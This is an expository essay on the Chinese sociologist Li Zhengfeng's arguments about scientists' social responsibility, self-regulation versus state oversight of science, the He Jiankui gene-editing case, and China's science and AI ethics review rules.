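# Li Zhengfeng on scientists' social responsibility and the self-governance of science

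## Who Li Zhengfeng is, and the ideas about science behind the argument

Li Zhengfeng (李正风) is a sociologist of science at Tsinghua University in Beijing. One of Li's main subjects is science and technology ethics governance (科技伦理治理), the Chinese policy term for the norms, review bodies, education and rules that keep research and technology within ethical limits. Li joined Tsinghua in 1997 and became a professor in 2002, according to *Zhengfeng Li*, a directory entry from Asia Growth Partners. Tsinghua University's official profile, *Li Zhengfeng*, lists Li as a professor in the Department of Sociology, director of a research centre on the joint development of science and society, and deputy director of the Center for Science & Technology Development and Governance. Li has chaired the sociology-of-science section of the Chinese Sociological Association and is an associate editor-in-chief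 of the journals *Studies in Science of Science* and *Cultures of Science*. Li belonged to the group that drafted China's national science and technology programme for 2006–2020, and to the expert group on the revision of the Science and Technology Progress Law, the country's framework statute for science policy.

Li's book *The Mode of Production and Evolution of Scientific Knowledge* came out in 2006. *如何看待科学顾问的身份困境* ("How to understand the identity dilemma of science advisers"; Yin and Li, 2012) discusses the position of scientists who advise governments. *工程伦理* ("Engineering ethics"; Li, Wang and Cong, 2016) is a textbook for engineering students. Li published two articles in the journal *East Asian Science, Technology and Society* in June 2018, according to the bibliographic index IsisCB. One, with Han Junhui, is on the causes of academic misconduct, and the other, with Lu Xiao, is on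 the history of science and technology studies in mainland China. Li has since written about governance, in a 2021 paper on trust and a 2024 paper on new technologies.

### Merton's norms and how scientists enforce them

Scholars in Li's field have long asked how far scientists can govern their own conduct, and much of the vocabulary for discussing this question comes from the American sociologist Robert K. Merton of Columbia University. In *The Normative Structure of Science*, Merton (1942) described four norms, or shared expectations about how scientists should behave. Nobody had written these norms down as a code, but Merton inferred them from scientists' habits, their writings about the scientific spirit, and their indignation when a colleague broke the rules.

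Merton was writing during the Second World War with Nazi Germany's treatment of its scientists in mind, and his first norm, universalism, reads as a reply to it. It requires scientists to judge a claim by impersonal criteria, whatever the race, nationality or standing of the person who makes it. Merton's example was that no Nuremberg decree could invalidate the Haber process, the method of synthesizing ammonia devised by the German chemist Fritz Haber, who was of Jewish descent. The second norm is communal ownership of results, which Merton called "communism", though he didn't mean the political movement. Discoverers are entitled to credit for their results but have no other claim to them. Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century natural philosopher, has a mixed reputation because he left important discoveries unpublished. Merton cites Aldous Huxley, who admired Cavendish's genius but found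 him "selfish and anti-social".

The norm of disinterestedness describes a form of control that works on people with all sorts of motives. It does not assume that scientists are unselfish, and Merton saw no satisfactory evidence that they are. A physicist who wants to pass off a false result faces other physicists who can test it, unlike a doctor who wants to sell a worthless cure to a patient who cannot. The last norm, organized scepticism, tells scientists to suspend judgement until the evidence is in, even on matters that a church or a state treats as closed. Under that norm, the assertion of Nazi ideologues that the great physicists were "almost exclusively Aryans" should be checked like any other factual claim.

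The norms need no state to enforce them, because the reward system largely does so. Scientists gain little from a discovery except recognition, and to get it they must publish, which exposes their work to the people best able to find fault with it, many of them competitors. Peer review, in which fellow specialists judge a manuscript or a grant application before anyone prints or funds it, makes this scrutiny routine. Disputes over who made a discovery first, such as the one between the followers of Newton and Leibniz over the calculus, are also part of the system. Liu (2014), in *科学的社会规范* ("The social norms of science"), a Chinese review of Merton's collected essays, explains that Merton saw them as protests against a breach of the rules on credit, where others had seen only vanity. Together these practices amount to self-regulation, the control of research conduct by scientists and their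 own bodies through norms, peer judgement and codes. Merton thought this control severe, "to a degree perhaps unparalleled in any other field". His point was partly political. According to *Merton's 'Norms' in Political and Intellectual Context* (2007), his description of science as already intensely policed was aimed partly at the view on the American Left that complex societies need regulation but that science should be free of control.

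The policing works less well than Merton supposed. From the 1970s, sociologists went into laboratories and found researchers who guarded their findings and clung to their theories. Mallick's course notes, *Counter Norms*, pair each of Merton's norms with an opposite that also guides behaviour. Open communication is paired with secrecy, for example, and judging a paper on merit with judging it by its author's reputation. Merton documented a version of this reliance on reputation and named it the Matthew effect. Famous scientists get more credit than unknown ones for comparable work, and the credit brings them money and posts. Liu notes Merton's warning that this can harden into an illusion of authority that violates universalism. The least credible part of Merton's account today is the remark in his 1942 essay about the "virtual absence of fraud" in science.

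Merton recognized that peer control works only as long as scientists answer mainly to their peers. When they deal mainly with lay people, who cannot tell sound claims from spurious ones, they again have an incentive to evade the norms.

### The social contract of science

The social contract of science is the idea that society gives science money and autonomy in return for useful knowledge and honest conduct. Its central inference is that if scientists keep one another honest, a government can fund them without watching them closely. In the best-known version of the idea, from 1988, the physicist Harvey Brooks wrote that science promised social benefits and received "an unusual degree of self-governance and financial support free of strings". Lisa Margonelli quotes Brooks in *No Longer Free of Strings* (2025), an editor's essay in the American policy magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*.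 She also identifies the underlying assumption that new technology, jobs and national security would follow "almost automatically" from first-class universities. The political scientist David Guston ties the bargain to Merton, writing in *Social Contract for Science* that science could have its autonomy because its members maintained their integrity by upholding group norms.

The bargain has a weak point because researchers know far more about their work than the people who pay for it. Guston traced the consequences in *Retiring the Social Contract for Science*, an essay published in Issues in Science and Technology in 2000. A government may choose the wrong researchers, and it cannot easily tell whether those it has chosen are cutting corners. Peer review addresses the first problem by letting scientists choose among scientists. It also limits the state's power over science, because officials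 supply the money but don't decide which research is good. For about thirty years after the war, the American government relied on little more than trust to deal with the second problem.

This trust broke down around 1980. Congressional committees looked into cases of scientific misconduct, and Philip Handler, then president of the National Academy of Sciences, assured them that it would never be a problem, because scientists dealt with it in "an effective, democratic, and self-correcting mode". Congress was not persuaded and required institutions that applied for federal money to adopt procedures for handling allegations. Further pressure led to the creation of a federal office, now the Office of Research Integrity, to oversee the investigations. Over the same years, Congress stopped assuming that research would lead to useful products by itself. The Bayh–Dole Act of 1980 and related laws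 let universities own and license inventions made with public funding.

Guston thought these measures ended the social contract because they replaced trust with monitoring and incentives. But they did not place science under external regulation, meaning control of research conduct from outside the profession by law, administrative rules and penalties. Universities still investigated their own staff under the oversight of a federal office, and lawyers and educators worked beside scientists. Guston called this "collaborative assurance". It is much closer than Handler's position to the shared governance that Li argues for.

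Other critics doubt that there was ever a contract to end. In the same year, the philosophers Robert Frodeman and Carl Mitcham pointed out in *Beyond the Social Contract Myth*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that no such agreement ever took place and that the metaphor misleads. Parties to a contract owe each other only what its terms require, and only once they have signed, but scientists have obligations to other people with or without a contract. The metaphor also covers only publicly funded science. Frodeman and Mitcham observed that if science is seen as a contract, citizens can ask whether their taxes should fund human cloning, but not whether anyone should do it. This seems the most damaging objection, because companies now do a great deal of consequential research. Heather Douglas, another philosopher, told Margonelli that the contract had been "a useful myth" but a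 corrosive one, which protected science's funding and kept politics out.

By 2025 this protection had failed in the United States. Margonelli judged the contract "clearly defunct" because the federal government had cut research funding, moved its investment away from universities and cast doubt on scientific findings. This was a harsher break than the one Guston described, in which the government added oversight but kept funding research. In 2026 the sociologists Natalie Aviles and Janet Vertesi, writing in Issues in Science and Technology's *Merton Redux*, reported that staff at the National Institutes of Health were alarmed at the cancellation of grants that had already passed peer review, and at an instruction to put the president's agenda ahead of peer review in awarding new ones. Sociologists had shown that scientists often fall short of Merton's norms, but Aviles and Vertesi propose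 reading the norms as a prescription. On this reading, Merton was asking which institutions could protect inquiry from an authoritarian state, and his answer was a dispersed system in which no single authority controls the rest. *Autonomy Is the Pulsing Heart of Science*, a reply in the same magazine, welcomed the return to Merton and treated the freedom of the individual scientist as central.

The reassessment matters for any argument about self-regulation because it shows that the norms of science depend partly on the state. Scientists can police one another only while the state lets their judgments count. But the reassessment describes the United States. The Chinese argument starts from a state that attaches conditions to its funding and writes fifteen-year programmes for science, one of which Li helped to draft.

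### Research integrity and social responsibility

Douglas and T. Y. Branch, whom Margonelli quotes, argue that the postwar bargain exempted basic researchers from responsibility for the effects of their work on society, and that thinking about those effects would only have distracted them from the pursuit of truth.

Merton's norms cannot make up for this because peers test whether a result is true, not how people later use it. The Haber process held up in every laboratory that tried it. It has since fed a large part of the world through fertilizer, and in the First World War it supplied German explosives factories. Perfect honesty among chemists would not have changed either use. Research integrity and social responsibility are therefore separate duties. Research integrity covers what Frodeman and Mitcham call internal obligations: honest data, fair review, and credit to others. Social responsibility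 covers the external ones, which include avoiding harm and using knowledge for good. The Japanese scientist Ikeuchi, in *科学者の倫理と社会的責任* ("The ethics and social responsibility of scientists"), places a third duty between them, which is to explain to taxpayers what their money is for. Ikeuchi defines social responsibility modestly but specifically, as a duty to tell everyone else what only specialists are in a position to know.

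The two duties can also conflict. Merton held that scientists condemn the suppression of a discovery even when the discoverer has no ulterior motive. A biologist who finds a way to make a virus more dangerous may have good reason to suppress it. Doing so would break the same norm that Cavendish broke, but publishing the finding might be socially irresponsible.

The second duty emerged in stages, usually after a shock. In a footnote added to the 1942 essay, Merton remarked that the explosion at Hiroshima had "jarred many more scientists" into awareness of the social consequences of their work. In the 1970s, the risks of genetic research led the United States to set up a standing advisory committee on recombinant DNA, though Guston points out that even this did not change the government's basic assumption of scientific integrity. In 1997, the ecologist Jane Lubchenco called on scientists to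 define a new contract in response to human damage to the planet, and in 1999 a World Conference on Science asked for one that would restate what science owes society.

Chinese philosophers have discussed the same questions. Cao, in *科学家和工程师的伦理责任* ("The ethical responsibility of scientists and engineers"), asks whether scientists have any special duties beyond being good citizens. Liu Dachun, in *现代科技的伦理反思* ("Ethical reflection on modern technology"), answers that the social norms of science and the ethical responsibility of scientists are consistent with each other. That may be true in general, but the case of the virus suggests that someone has to make them consistent. More recently Wang, who is at Tsinghua and has written with Li, observed in *The Identity Dilemma in S&T Ethics Research* that the meaning of the Chinese term for science and technology ethics (科技伦理) has broadened from the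 ethics of research and of particular technologies towards a social ethics for a technological age.

### What Li has written on these questions

Everything so far is other people's theory. Li's own contributions are more specific, and several of them are joint work.

Merton explained scientists' honesty by the structure of science rather than by their character, and Han and Li explain dishonesty the same way in their 2018 article, *How Metrics-Based Academic Evaluation Could Systematically Induce Academic Misconduct*. According to *Zhengfeng Li*, the author page on EASTS, the journal that published it, the article draws on a case of "postproduction misconduct" that ended with the publisher BioMed Central retracting papers. If an institution evaluates its researchers by numbers, it gives them a reason to produce those numbers, and the reputation that was supposed to keep them honest becomes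 a reason to cheat. The argument does not obviously favour either side in the dispute over self-regulation. One could conclude that administrators should count less and leave more to peer judgement, or that peer judgement was too weak to withstand the pressure.

The article on science advisers considers scientists working outside the community of their peers. Yin was its first and corresponding author, so the argument is at least as much Yin's as Li's. Yin and Li observe that policy increasingly needs expert knowledge, while confidence in the objectivity and certainty of that knowledge has weakened. Advisers are supposed to supply facts, but actual decisions mix judgements of fact with judgements of value, and what is true may be hard to reconcile with what is politically reasonable. This is the "identity dilemma" of the title. Yin and Li conclude that expertise has a distinctive but limited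 role in decisions. Merton's norms give advisers little help here, since they govern how scientists establish facts. If that is right, scientists have no special authority over the value questions their work raises, and the case for letting them settle those questions among themselves is much weaker.

The textbook approaches responsibility through training. According to the publisher's flyer, Tsinghua University Press' *工程伦理*, it aims to give engineers ethical awareness and a sense of responsibility, teach them the basic norms of engineering ethics and improve their ability to make ethical decisions. Half of the book covers general concepts and problems common to all engineering, the other half covers the problems of particular fields, and it uses cases to teach. The national committee for professional engineering degrees organized the writing of the book, which gives it a wider reach than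 most works of ethics. Training of this kind strengthens self-restraint, which Li clearly takes seriously. But Li (2021), in *Constructing the Trust Relationship of Sci-Technology Ethics Governance Community*, holds that effective governance needs many parties and rests on trust between them.

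## How Li divides ethics governance between scientists, institutions and the state

Li made the case for shared governance to a general audience in an interview with China News Service, a state-run agency, after the Chinese leadership had issued national guidelines on science and technology ethics in March 2022. Li argued that modern science took institutional form in the West and grew faster there, so Western countries saw its risks and began to govern them sooner. In the 1960s, the scientifically advanced countries of Europe and America set up the first ethics review committees. These committees, usually inside a research institution or company, assess a project's ethical risks and can approve, change or stop it. Li said a mature system has since developed in those countries "from the bottom up".

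Li thinks China cannot repeat that history, because it started late and because science has changed. Britain and Germany became scientific powers when researchers mostly studied mechanical motion and inorganic matter. China set itself the same goal in 2016, but is pursuing it with life sciences and information technologies that study human beings, where almost every step raises an ethical question. It therefore has to build a whole system of ethics governance in a short time. Li does not say who must lead the effort, but the reasoning supports leadership by the state, because a government can order every university to set up a committee, while waiting for researchers to do so on their own initiative may take decades.

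The contrast with the West is slightly oversimplified, because pressure from Congress also helped build the American system, as Guston's history of the misconduct rules shows. Li does not treat the Western system as a model to copy, since traditions and institutions differ and the best mechanism in one country may not be the best in another.

Near the end of the interview, Li says that ethical norms have developed to match administrative controls and legal constraints, and are "no longer entirely soft constraints". A soft constraint works through conscience and the opinion of colleagues. It becomes harder when a researcher who ignores it can lose a permit, a grant or a job. Li welcomes this change rather than calling for scientists to police themselves, but insists that governance should steer science and not hinder it.

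### Trust inside the governance community

In the 2021 paper, written with Liu Shiyao for the journal *Science and Society* (volume 11, issue 4), Li proposed trust as the bond that several parties need in order to govern together. The paper places ethics governance in a "risk society", the sociologist Ulrich Beck's term for a society preoccupied with dangers that its own technology has created. Li uses the term "governance community" for the scientists, institutions, companies, government and public who must deal with these dangers together and who share the risks and duties of ethics governance.

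Trust is supposed to let these parties share risk and responsibility, make them depend on one another, and lower the cost of governing. Suppose, to use an example that is not Li's, that a biologist notices halfway through a project that the virus under study has become more infectious. If the biologist expects the university to help and the ministry to be fair, the biologist reports the change early, and all three deal with a problem that might otherwise have been hidden. If the ministry also trusts the university's review committee, it can check a sample of the committee's decisions instead of repeating every review.

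In Li's model, all the parties trust one another and also follow rules, whereas in the old American bargain the government trusted scientists and did not supervise them. This trust begins within the governance community, on the three dimensions of "system, culture and capital". System presumably means rules that make each party's behaviour predictable, culture means shared values, and capital means the reputations and relationships that parties build up by dealing with one another. The parties then extend trust outwards, eventually to other countries. For this last step, according to the interview, governments should agree on international standards and conventions and give up "parochial national protectionism and nationalism".

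This account is somewhat circular, since the community needs trust to get started and its institutions are also meant to produce trust. That is probably harmless, because ordinary working relationships grow the same way. Inequality between the parties is a bigger problem, because a ministry can punish a university that abuses its trust, but a university has no comparable remedy against a ministry.

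### What each party does

Li's texts do not list everyone's duties in one place, but a reader can piece most of them together. Scientists restrain themselves, and their learned societies organize peer judgement. Universities, hospitals and companies run ethics review committees and train their staff. The state supervises the use of public money, makes rules and ensures they are enforced. The public learns enough to take part, and the media help monitor the other groups.

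Wang, Wen and Li (2024), in *Problem Awareness of Ethical Governance of Science and Technology*, explain why the list is so long. They use "science and technology ethics" in its broader, social sense, which covers how people spread and use a technology as well as how researchers develop it. In this sense, any member of society, not only scientists, can create an ethical problem or help to govern one. They acknowledge that broad participation is still far off. Only 14.14 per cent of Chinese citizens counted as scientifically literate in 2023. They also leave for future research the question of how to set the boundaries between the duties of government, scientists, companies and the public, so Li has outlined a set of roles but has not allocated powers among them.

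### Li's argument for self-governance

Li's clearest argument for self-governance is older and concerns research integrity rather than new technologies. In March 2014 the China Association for Science and Technology, the national federation of learned societies, held a symposium on research conduct. Li's contribution appears in *"科学道德与科技评价"专家笔谈* ("Expert essays on scientific morality and the evaluation of science and technology", 2014). In it, Li accepted that government has a legitimate role, which includes supplying resources and making sure researchers use them properly, and noted that government's role in research integrity was growing worldwide.

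In China, however, Li saw an additional reason for the growth. The scientific community was weak at disciplining and governing itself, and the government had filled the gap. In doing so it overstepped its proper limits, managing too much in too much detail and substituting administrative measures for academic autonomy. Li wanted the government to hand some of its powers to scientific bodies, and wanted learned societies in particular to do more. Only peers, not paper counts, can identify a real breakthrough, and a learned society is an orderly way of bringing peers together.

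The 2014 text makes a stronger claim for self-regulation than any of Li's later texts. It also argues that the state overreaches partly because scientists fail to govern themselves. If this is right, scientists who want more autonomy should start by disciplining one another. But the causation could also run the other way, since learned societies get little practice at governing themselves when officials decide everything.

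The same text shows why Li does not leave governance to scientists alone. China already had about as many rules on misconduct as other countries, but many people did not take them seriously because they doubted anyone would enforce them. Li proposed making evaluations open so that scientists and journalists could check how they were made. Li also described universities that campaigned to get their professors elected to the national academies, sometimes by inflating the professors' achievements, because each new academician brought the university more resources. People tended to regard this as a rational choice. Colleagues have little reason to object when their whole institution benefits from breaking a norm.

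### What scientists can do that the law cannot

Self-regulation has some advantages that legislation cannot easily match. Li and Liu Yaoyao (2024) observe in *Grasping the New Characteristics of New Sci-Tech Revolution and Its Ethical Issues* that ethical problems now arise during research itself, before there is a product to regulate. The problems are also highly specialized, and so uncertain that existing ethical frameworks often do not fit them. This implies, although Li and Liu do not say so, that researchers will often be the first to see a danger and the best able to understand it. Li's work therefore gives some support to two arguments for self-regulation, expert knowledge and early warning. It does not make a third argument, that scientists act faster than officials. Li and Liu want agile governance, in which rules are made in short steps and revised as a technology and its risks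 change, but they ask this of the whole system.

Du Peng and Li Feng (2016), in *Top-down Management or Autonomy of Scientific Community*, make the argument from expertise more boldly. They compare science to a guild and argue that its work is so uncertain that only the practitioners doing it can control it, mainly through reputation. Like Li Zhengfeng, they think this internal control works poorly in China, and they trace the country's problems with research evaluation to that failure.

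The standard example of scientists acting before the law does comes from the United States, where biologists learned in the early 1970s to join DNA from different organisms. Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, recounts how Paul Berg of Stanford and colleagues published a letter asking scientists to "voluntarily defer" certain experiments until they could hold a conference. Nobody had been harmed and no data showed a hazard, so a legislature would have had little to act on. As far as anyone knows, researchers kept to the moratorium. At a three-day conference at Asilomar, California, in 1975, they agreed on guidelines that matched the level of containment to each experiment's estimated risk, and these became the basis of American regulation.

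Asilomar also shows that such a process can leave out people and topics. About 150 molecular biologists attended, with a handful of lawyers and one bioethicist. The agenda omitted biological warfare and gene therapy, and critics have asked whether the scientists were trying to avoid stricter rules from outside. Li and Liu recommend that review committees balance scientists with scholars from the humanities. That would address the narrow membership, but not the suspicion about the scientists' motives.

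Other limits are harder for scientists to fix themselves. They can refuse to publish, fund or work with an offender, but they cannot seize laboratory records or send anyone to prison. Their disapproval has little effect on a company that keeps its results secret, or on anyone who no longer cares what colleagues think. They may also share an interest in ignoring misconduct. Hu Chunyan (2014), in *The Analysis on Approaches of Scientific Community Achieving Public Accountability*, describes science as partly a political process in which a few leading figures may use their influence for private gain, and looks to public accountability as a check. Li's account of the academy elections makes a similar point about shared interests, and Li's complaint about unenforced rules implies that punishment is needed. Li does not develop the argument that scientists have difficulty holding outsiders to their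 rules, though it would explain why companies belong in the governance community.

### The official scheme

The 2022 guidelines that Li discussed in the interview are the *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics*, issued by the General Offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and of the State Council, China's cabinet. The document calls for many participants and for "combining institutional regulation and self-restraint", which is close to Li's position, but it divides responsibilities much more specifically than Li does.

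A National Science and Technology Ethics Commission guides the whole system, and the Ministry of Science and Technology runs its secretariat. Universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies are mainly responsible for managing ethics. Those that work in life sciences, medicine or artificial intelligence, or whose research involves ethically sensitive areas, must have a review committee. Learned societies promote self-discipline in their fields. Individual researchers must study the rules, stay within what the committee approved, and report violations. Offenders can lose funding, honours and access to government-funded research, and Party members also face Party discipline.

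Li called the Opinions the start of a new phase of comprehensive governance, but they arrange the parties differently from Li's 2021 paper, which describes a governance community whose members depend on one another. Under the Opinions, institutions answer to government departments, which report to the national commission, and all of them work under the Party's "centralized and unified leadership". The Opinions encourage "reasonable participation" by the public, but their section on public communication is mostly about guiding people to see ethical issues scientifically. Self-restraint in the Opinions means that researchers willingly follow rules largely written by others, whereas self-government in Li's 2014 text meant that scientists made some of the judgements themselves.

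Pan Jianhong and Yang Shanshan (2023), in *Promote Ethical Governance of Science and Technology with the Practical Mechanism of Scientific Community*, give scientists a larger place than the guidelines do. They treat the scientific community as one of the bodies that govern ethics. It can write standards for its field, advise on difficult cases, and teach both researchers and the public. Scientists who share values and work in a stable network can also punish an offender through reputation, by condemning them and carrying out a "social expulsion".

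Pan and Yang acknowledge that Chinese law does not clearly define what the scientific community may do in ethics governance, that the community's capacity is weak, and that few members of the public know or recognize it. Their first remedy is for the state to write the community's role into law. This is sensible, because a learned society with no legal standing is easy to ignore, but it makes even their version of scientific self-government depend on the state to grant the powers.

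### The He Jiankui case

In November 2018, the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced at a summit in Hong Kong that babies had been born from human embryos he had altered with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Three such babies were eventually born. China already prohibited these experiments, and scientists almost everywhere regarded them as premature. The prohibition, the scientific norm and local ethics review all failed to stop him. The court that later convicted He found that his team had forged its ethics approval, and a review committee can't reject a project it isn't shown.

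Chinese scientists reacted quickly. Pan and Yang record that the national societies for cell biology and genetics issued a joint statement the following day, urging gene-editing specialists to follow their field's rules. Joy Zhang, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Kathleen Vogel report in *Chinese Academics Are Becoming a Force for Good Governance* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2023) that within a day 122 scientists had also signed a statement that they "strongly oppose!!! and strongly condemn!!!" the research. The three attended the summit, where they noticed that many Western academics asked whether He was a product of the wider culture of science, while Chinese academics insisted that He was a rogue who had broken clear rules. Treating He as a rogue upheld those rules and protected colleagues who had followed them, but it also drew attention away from the institutions that had failed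 to notice his work.

Wang, Wen and Li contrast the broad condemnation from regulators and scientists with a more divided public, in which some people reasoned from consequences and others from duty, contract or virtue. This supports Li's insistence on a wider set of participants, because whether parents should ever be allowed to choose such an edit is not a question of fact for scientists to settle.

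The state then used powers that scientists lack, imprisoning He for illegal medical practice and bringing research on human genomes and embryos under the Civil Code and the Criminal Law. Scientists and scholars had pressed for these legal changes, and they also influenced the details of later rules. When the government published a 32-page draft regulation on genetic research, scholars from 16 institutions replied with 40 pages of revisions and called the ministry's approach nationalist and punitive. The final version included a number of their changes. Some Chinese academics wanted the law to restrain the government as well as the offender. They objected to He's conviction because they saw too little medical evidence of serious harm to support the charge.

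So far the case fits Li's view that norms need harder constraints behind them, but later events fit it less well. He Jiankui left prison in April 2022 and was soon promoting a new gene therapy to patients with the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The "social expulsion" that Pan and Yang describe had not ended his career, and even with the new laws, nobody seemed sure which state body was responsible for monitoring this work. In February 2023, an online forum that Zhang and colleagues had helped to found invited him to speak before about 110 participants, at least 70 of them Chinese academics. He refused to answer their questions, the mainstream Chinese press began to challenge his claims, and within 36 hours the online marketing to patients stopped. Zhang and colleagues took part in these events and sympathize with the academics, so their account is not neutral, but the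 order of events suggests that open questioning helped stop the marketing when official supervision had not.

The authorities silenced people who had spoken out, and several people who attended the event were pressured to delete any mention of it from social media. Chinese academics nevertheless released a consensus statement on 5 March that condemned He, asked for more accountable oversight and protested against the censorship around the case.

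### Can a community so close to the state govern itself?

Di Di of Santa Clara University and Elaine Howard Ecklund of Rice University studied interviews with 211 physicists in China, the United States and the United Kingdom. According to Rice's announcement of the results, the Chinese physicists often felt a greater obligation than the others to serve both their government and society. They also recognized a duty to benefit humanity as a whole, and often struggled to reconcile national obligations with international expectations about collaboration. American and British physicists, especially those with public funding, felt a strong duty to explain their work clearly to the public.

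The university's announcement reports tendencies but gives no percentages, and physicists may differ from biologists, who deal with ethics review far more often. The finding still points to a difficulty for Li's scheme, because scientists who see service to the government as part of their professional ethics may not act as a separate check on it. The formal structure also gives them little independence. Wang, Wen and Li note that a 2023 reform made the national ethics commission an expert committee led by the Central Science and Technology Commission, a Party body.

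American scientists were never fully separate from their state either, but the best reply is that closeness to the state can also give scientists influence over it. In 2003, after foreign criticism of a Shanghai researcher who had made human-rabbit embryos, the authorities quickly banned such work, although the researcher had approval for it. In 2015 another Chinese team provoked a similar outcry by editing human embryos that could not develop into babies. This time the ministries asked Zhai Xiaomei, who directed the national medical ethics committee, to draft a response. Some of those consulted wanted to denounce the work, but Zhai and other scholars pointed out that the team had broken no national or international rule, and the ministries accepted their advice. Their access to the ministries allowed the scholars to protect a colleague by holding officials to the existing rules.

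This influence is good evidence against the charge that Chinese scientists merely follow orders, but weaker evidence that they govern themselves, because it lasts only as long as officials choose to listen. Chinese bioethicists and lawyers spent years asking for ethical oversight to cover industry and other privately funded research, and Zhang and colleagues report that the government ignored them when it revised its review measures in February 2023. Li had gone further in 2014, proposing that the government hand over some decisions as well as take advice. Ten years later, Wang, Wen and Li set out research questions that include how to mark the limits of each participant's duties and how to strengthen the Communist Party's overall leadership of ethics governance.

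## How Li applies the argument to AI and other new technologies

The China News Service interviewer asked Li whether technology would "backfire" on humanity if nobody governed its ethics. Li applied the word to any human action or creation that ends up harming people, and thought the danger was real. Films about machines that control or destroy humanity are extreme illustrations of it, but Li thought they had usefully alarmed the public. Li said that as technology grows more powerful, its harms "may be beyond the control of mankind" and may affect the whole world, and named AI and biotechnology as fields where this could happen. Films do seem to shape the Chinese debate. Wang reports that people discussing technology ethics online often cite American blockbusters as evidence, and takes this as a sign that China has offered them too few ethical ideas of its own.

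Li does not explain how AI would escape control, and the interview does not distinguish between two dangers that call for different remedies. People may abuse a technology that works as its makers intended, or the makers may lose control of it. Scientists can agree not to build something they don't understand, but they have little power over a stranger who misuses a finished product. Preventing abuse is therefore mainly a matter for the law, while preventing loss of control depends more on the caution of experts. Li's most concrete example is the much more modest problem of how to use facial recognition without compromising the public's privacy, which Li thinks requires a sense of shared responsibility.

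### What is new about the new technologies

In their May 2024 paper, Li and Liu Yaoyao argue that advances in single fields drove earlier technological revolutions, whereas digital technology, AI and the life sciences now advance together and disrupt human life in three ways. First, machines now replace human thought as well as muscle, which unsettles the relation between master and tool and people's special status as the ones who understand and decide. Second, gene editing, synthetic biology and brain–computer interfaces alter human beings themselves, whereas earlier technology altered the world around them. Third, society's basic structure is becoming technical as cities and governments come to run on digital systems, so the values of the people who design those systems, and the unequal interests behind those values, become part of that structure.

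Wang, Wen and Li contrast new technologies too sharply with past ones. They themselves recall that steam power raised worries about working conditions and pollution, and that electrification concentrated capital and widened the gap between rich and poor. The replacement of thought is more convincing as something new, because most rules about responsibility assume that a person made the decision.

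Li and Liu derive six features of today's ethical problems from these disruptions. Some of the features favour self-regulation and others favour public rules, though Li and Liu don't say which.

Early onset and specialization both favour the experts, who are likely to notice a danger first and understand it best. Li and Liu point to early problems in AI, including the benchmarks used to test language models, privacy in the collection of huge datasets, and neural networks so opaque and unpredictable that traditional deterministic testing may no longer work. They also mention "dishonest anthropomorphism", in which a machine's humanlike features mislead people about what it is doing. The risks are also specialized. Those of an AI system whose decisions nobody can explain have little in common with those of gene editing, and Li and Liu doubt that anyone has enough information to write accurate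 principles for both.

It is harder to say whether growing uncertainty calls for legislation or professional self-governance. Li and Liu illustrate this uncertainty with gene editing, which is controversial because people understand so little about how genes work. They give no separate example for AI. A legislature cannot write detailed rules for a hazard nobody can describe, which seems to favour leaving the matter to professional judgement. But the professionals are uncertain too, and the people who would be harmed have a fair claim to help decide how much risk to take.

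The case for public rules is strongest when a technology causes problems across many industries or changes people's basic moral ideas. Digital technologies spread leaks of personal data, opaque algorithms and discriminatory data across industries, so no single profession can police the results. Wang, Wen and Li cite the Royal Free hospital in London, which gave the AI company DeepMind data on 1.6 million patients without their informed consent. Doctors and engineers both had professional standards, but patients still needed someone else to protect them. Li and Liu use "deep disruption" to mean that technology changes people's ideas of morality and of what a human being is. Technical expertise gives no one special authority to decide whether society should want such technology. Li and Liu's examples are mostly biological, such as the fear that people who can redesign their bodies will come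 to treat them as things.

The remaining feature is dependence on setting. Countries set different limits on the use of data, and Li and Liu note that people in Muslim countries have resisted some reproductive and stem-cell technologies. Attitudes can also vary within one country. Wang, Wen and Li cite a 2021 survey in which 81.52 per cent of Chinese respondents accepted a facial-recognition surveillance network, although facial recognition was one of the two technologies that people viewed most negatively. This variation weakens the case for a uniform professional code as much as the case for a uniform law.

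### Four remedies

Li and Liu recommend addressing deep disruption and uncertainty through agile governance, which proceeds in short, revisable steps, and preventive governance, which involves looking for ethical problems before they arise. They call for "value-sensitive design", in which engineers consider ethical values while designing a system, and for repeated assessment of the system's risks. These measures also suit problems that begin early, for which Li and Liu propose no separate remedy. The two approaches are in some tension, because prevention requires acting before the evidence is in, while agility means changing course when it arrives. The approaches fit together best where mistakes are reversible, as when a company can withdraw a bad chatbot, and less well where they are permanent, as when a child has inherited a gene edit.

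Li and Liu propose stronger ethics review to deal with specialization and dependence on setting, and so they want committees drawn from several disciplines. They also hope these committees will help formulate universal principles for China and the world, which is awkward given their own doubts about uniform principles.

They also ask for more research, including "social experiments" on technology ethics, though they don't describe one. Wang's later article suggests what such work might look like. Organizations around the world issued more than 200 sets of AI ethics guidelines between 2016 and 2022, and Wang complains that the guidelines restated principles but produced few practical measures. Wang would rather see surveys, case studies and simulations. In the Moral Machine project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for instance, people in different countries chose what a self-driving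 car should do in simulated emergencies, and researchers compared their choices. Wang regards even this project as a thought experiment, too simple to reproduce real social life, and sees more promise in simulations with many interacting AI agents.

Li and Liu propose education as the remedy for problems that spread everywhere. They want ethics courses for students and a public able to take part in governance. This is probably the slowest of the four remedies to work, and an educated public still needs some way to influence decisions.

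### China's rules for AI ethics review

In September 2023, ten Chinese government and scientific bodies issued the *Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (Trial)*, which turned the general duties in the 2022 Opinions into detailed procedures. The measures cover research on people and animals, and other research that could endanger health, the environment or public order. Organizations working in AI must set up a review committee if their research involves ethically sensitive areas.

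Outside experts must re-examine the committee's decision on seven kinds of high-risk work in the life sciences, medicine and AI. In *Interpretation and implementation reflection on the Measures for Scientific and Technological Ethics Review*, Zhou Weijia, Sun Yue and Zhou Jiyin (2024) welcome this as a move from self-discipline, where researchers and their employers had the final say, towards a system where experts and the public have it. The procedure they describe does give experts the final say, but it gives the public no vote.

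The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology then published draft rules specific to AI in August 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the draft into English as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026). Ten departments adopted the final version, the *Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial)*, on 20 March 2026, and the ministry announced it on 3 April. Under the final version, reviewers are to consider human well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, accountability and privacy.

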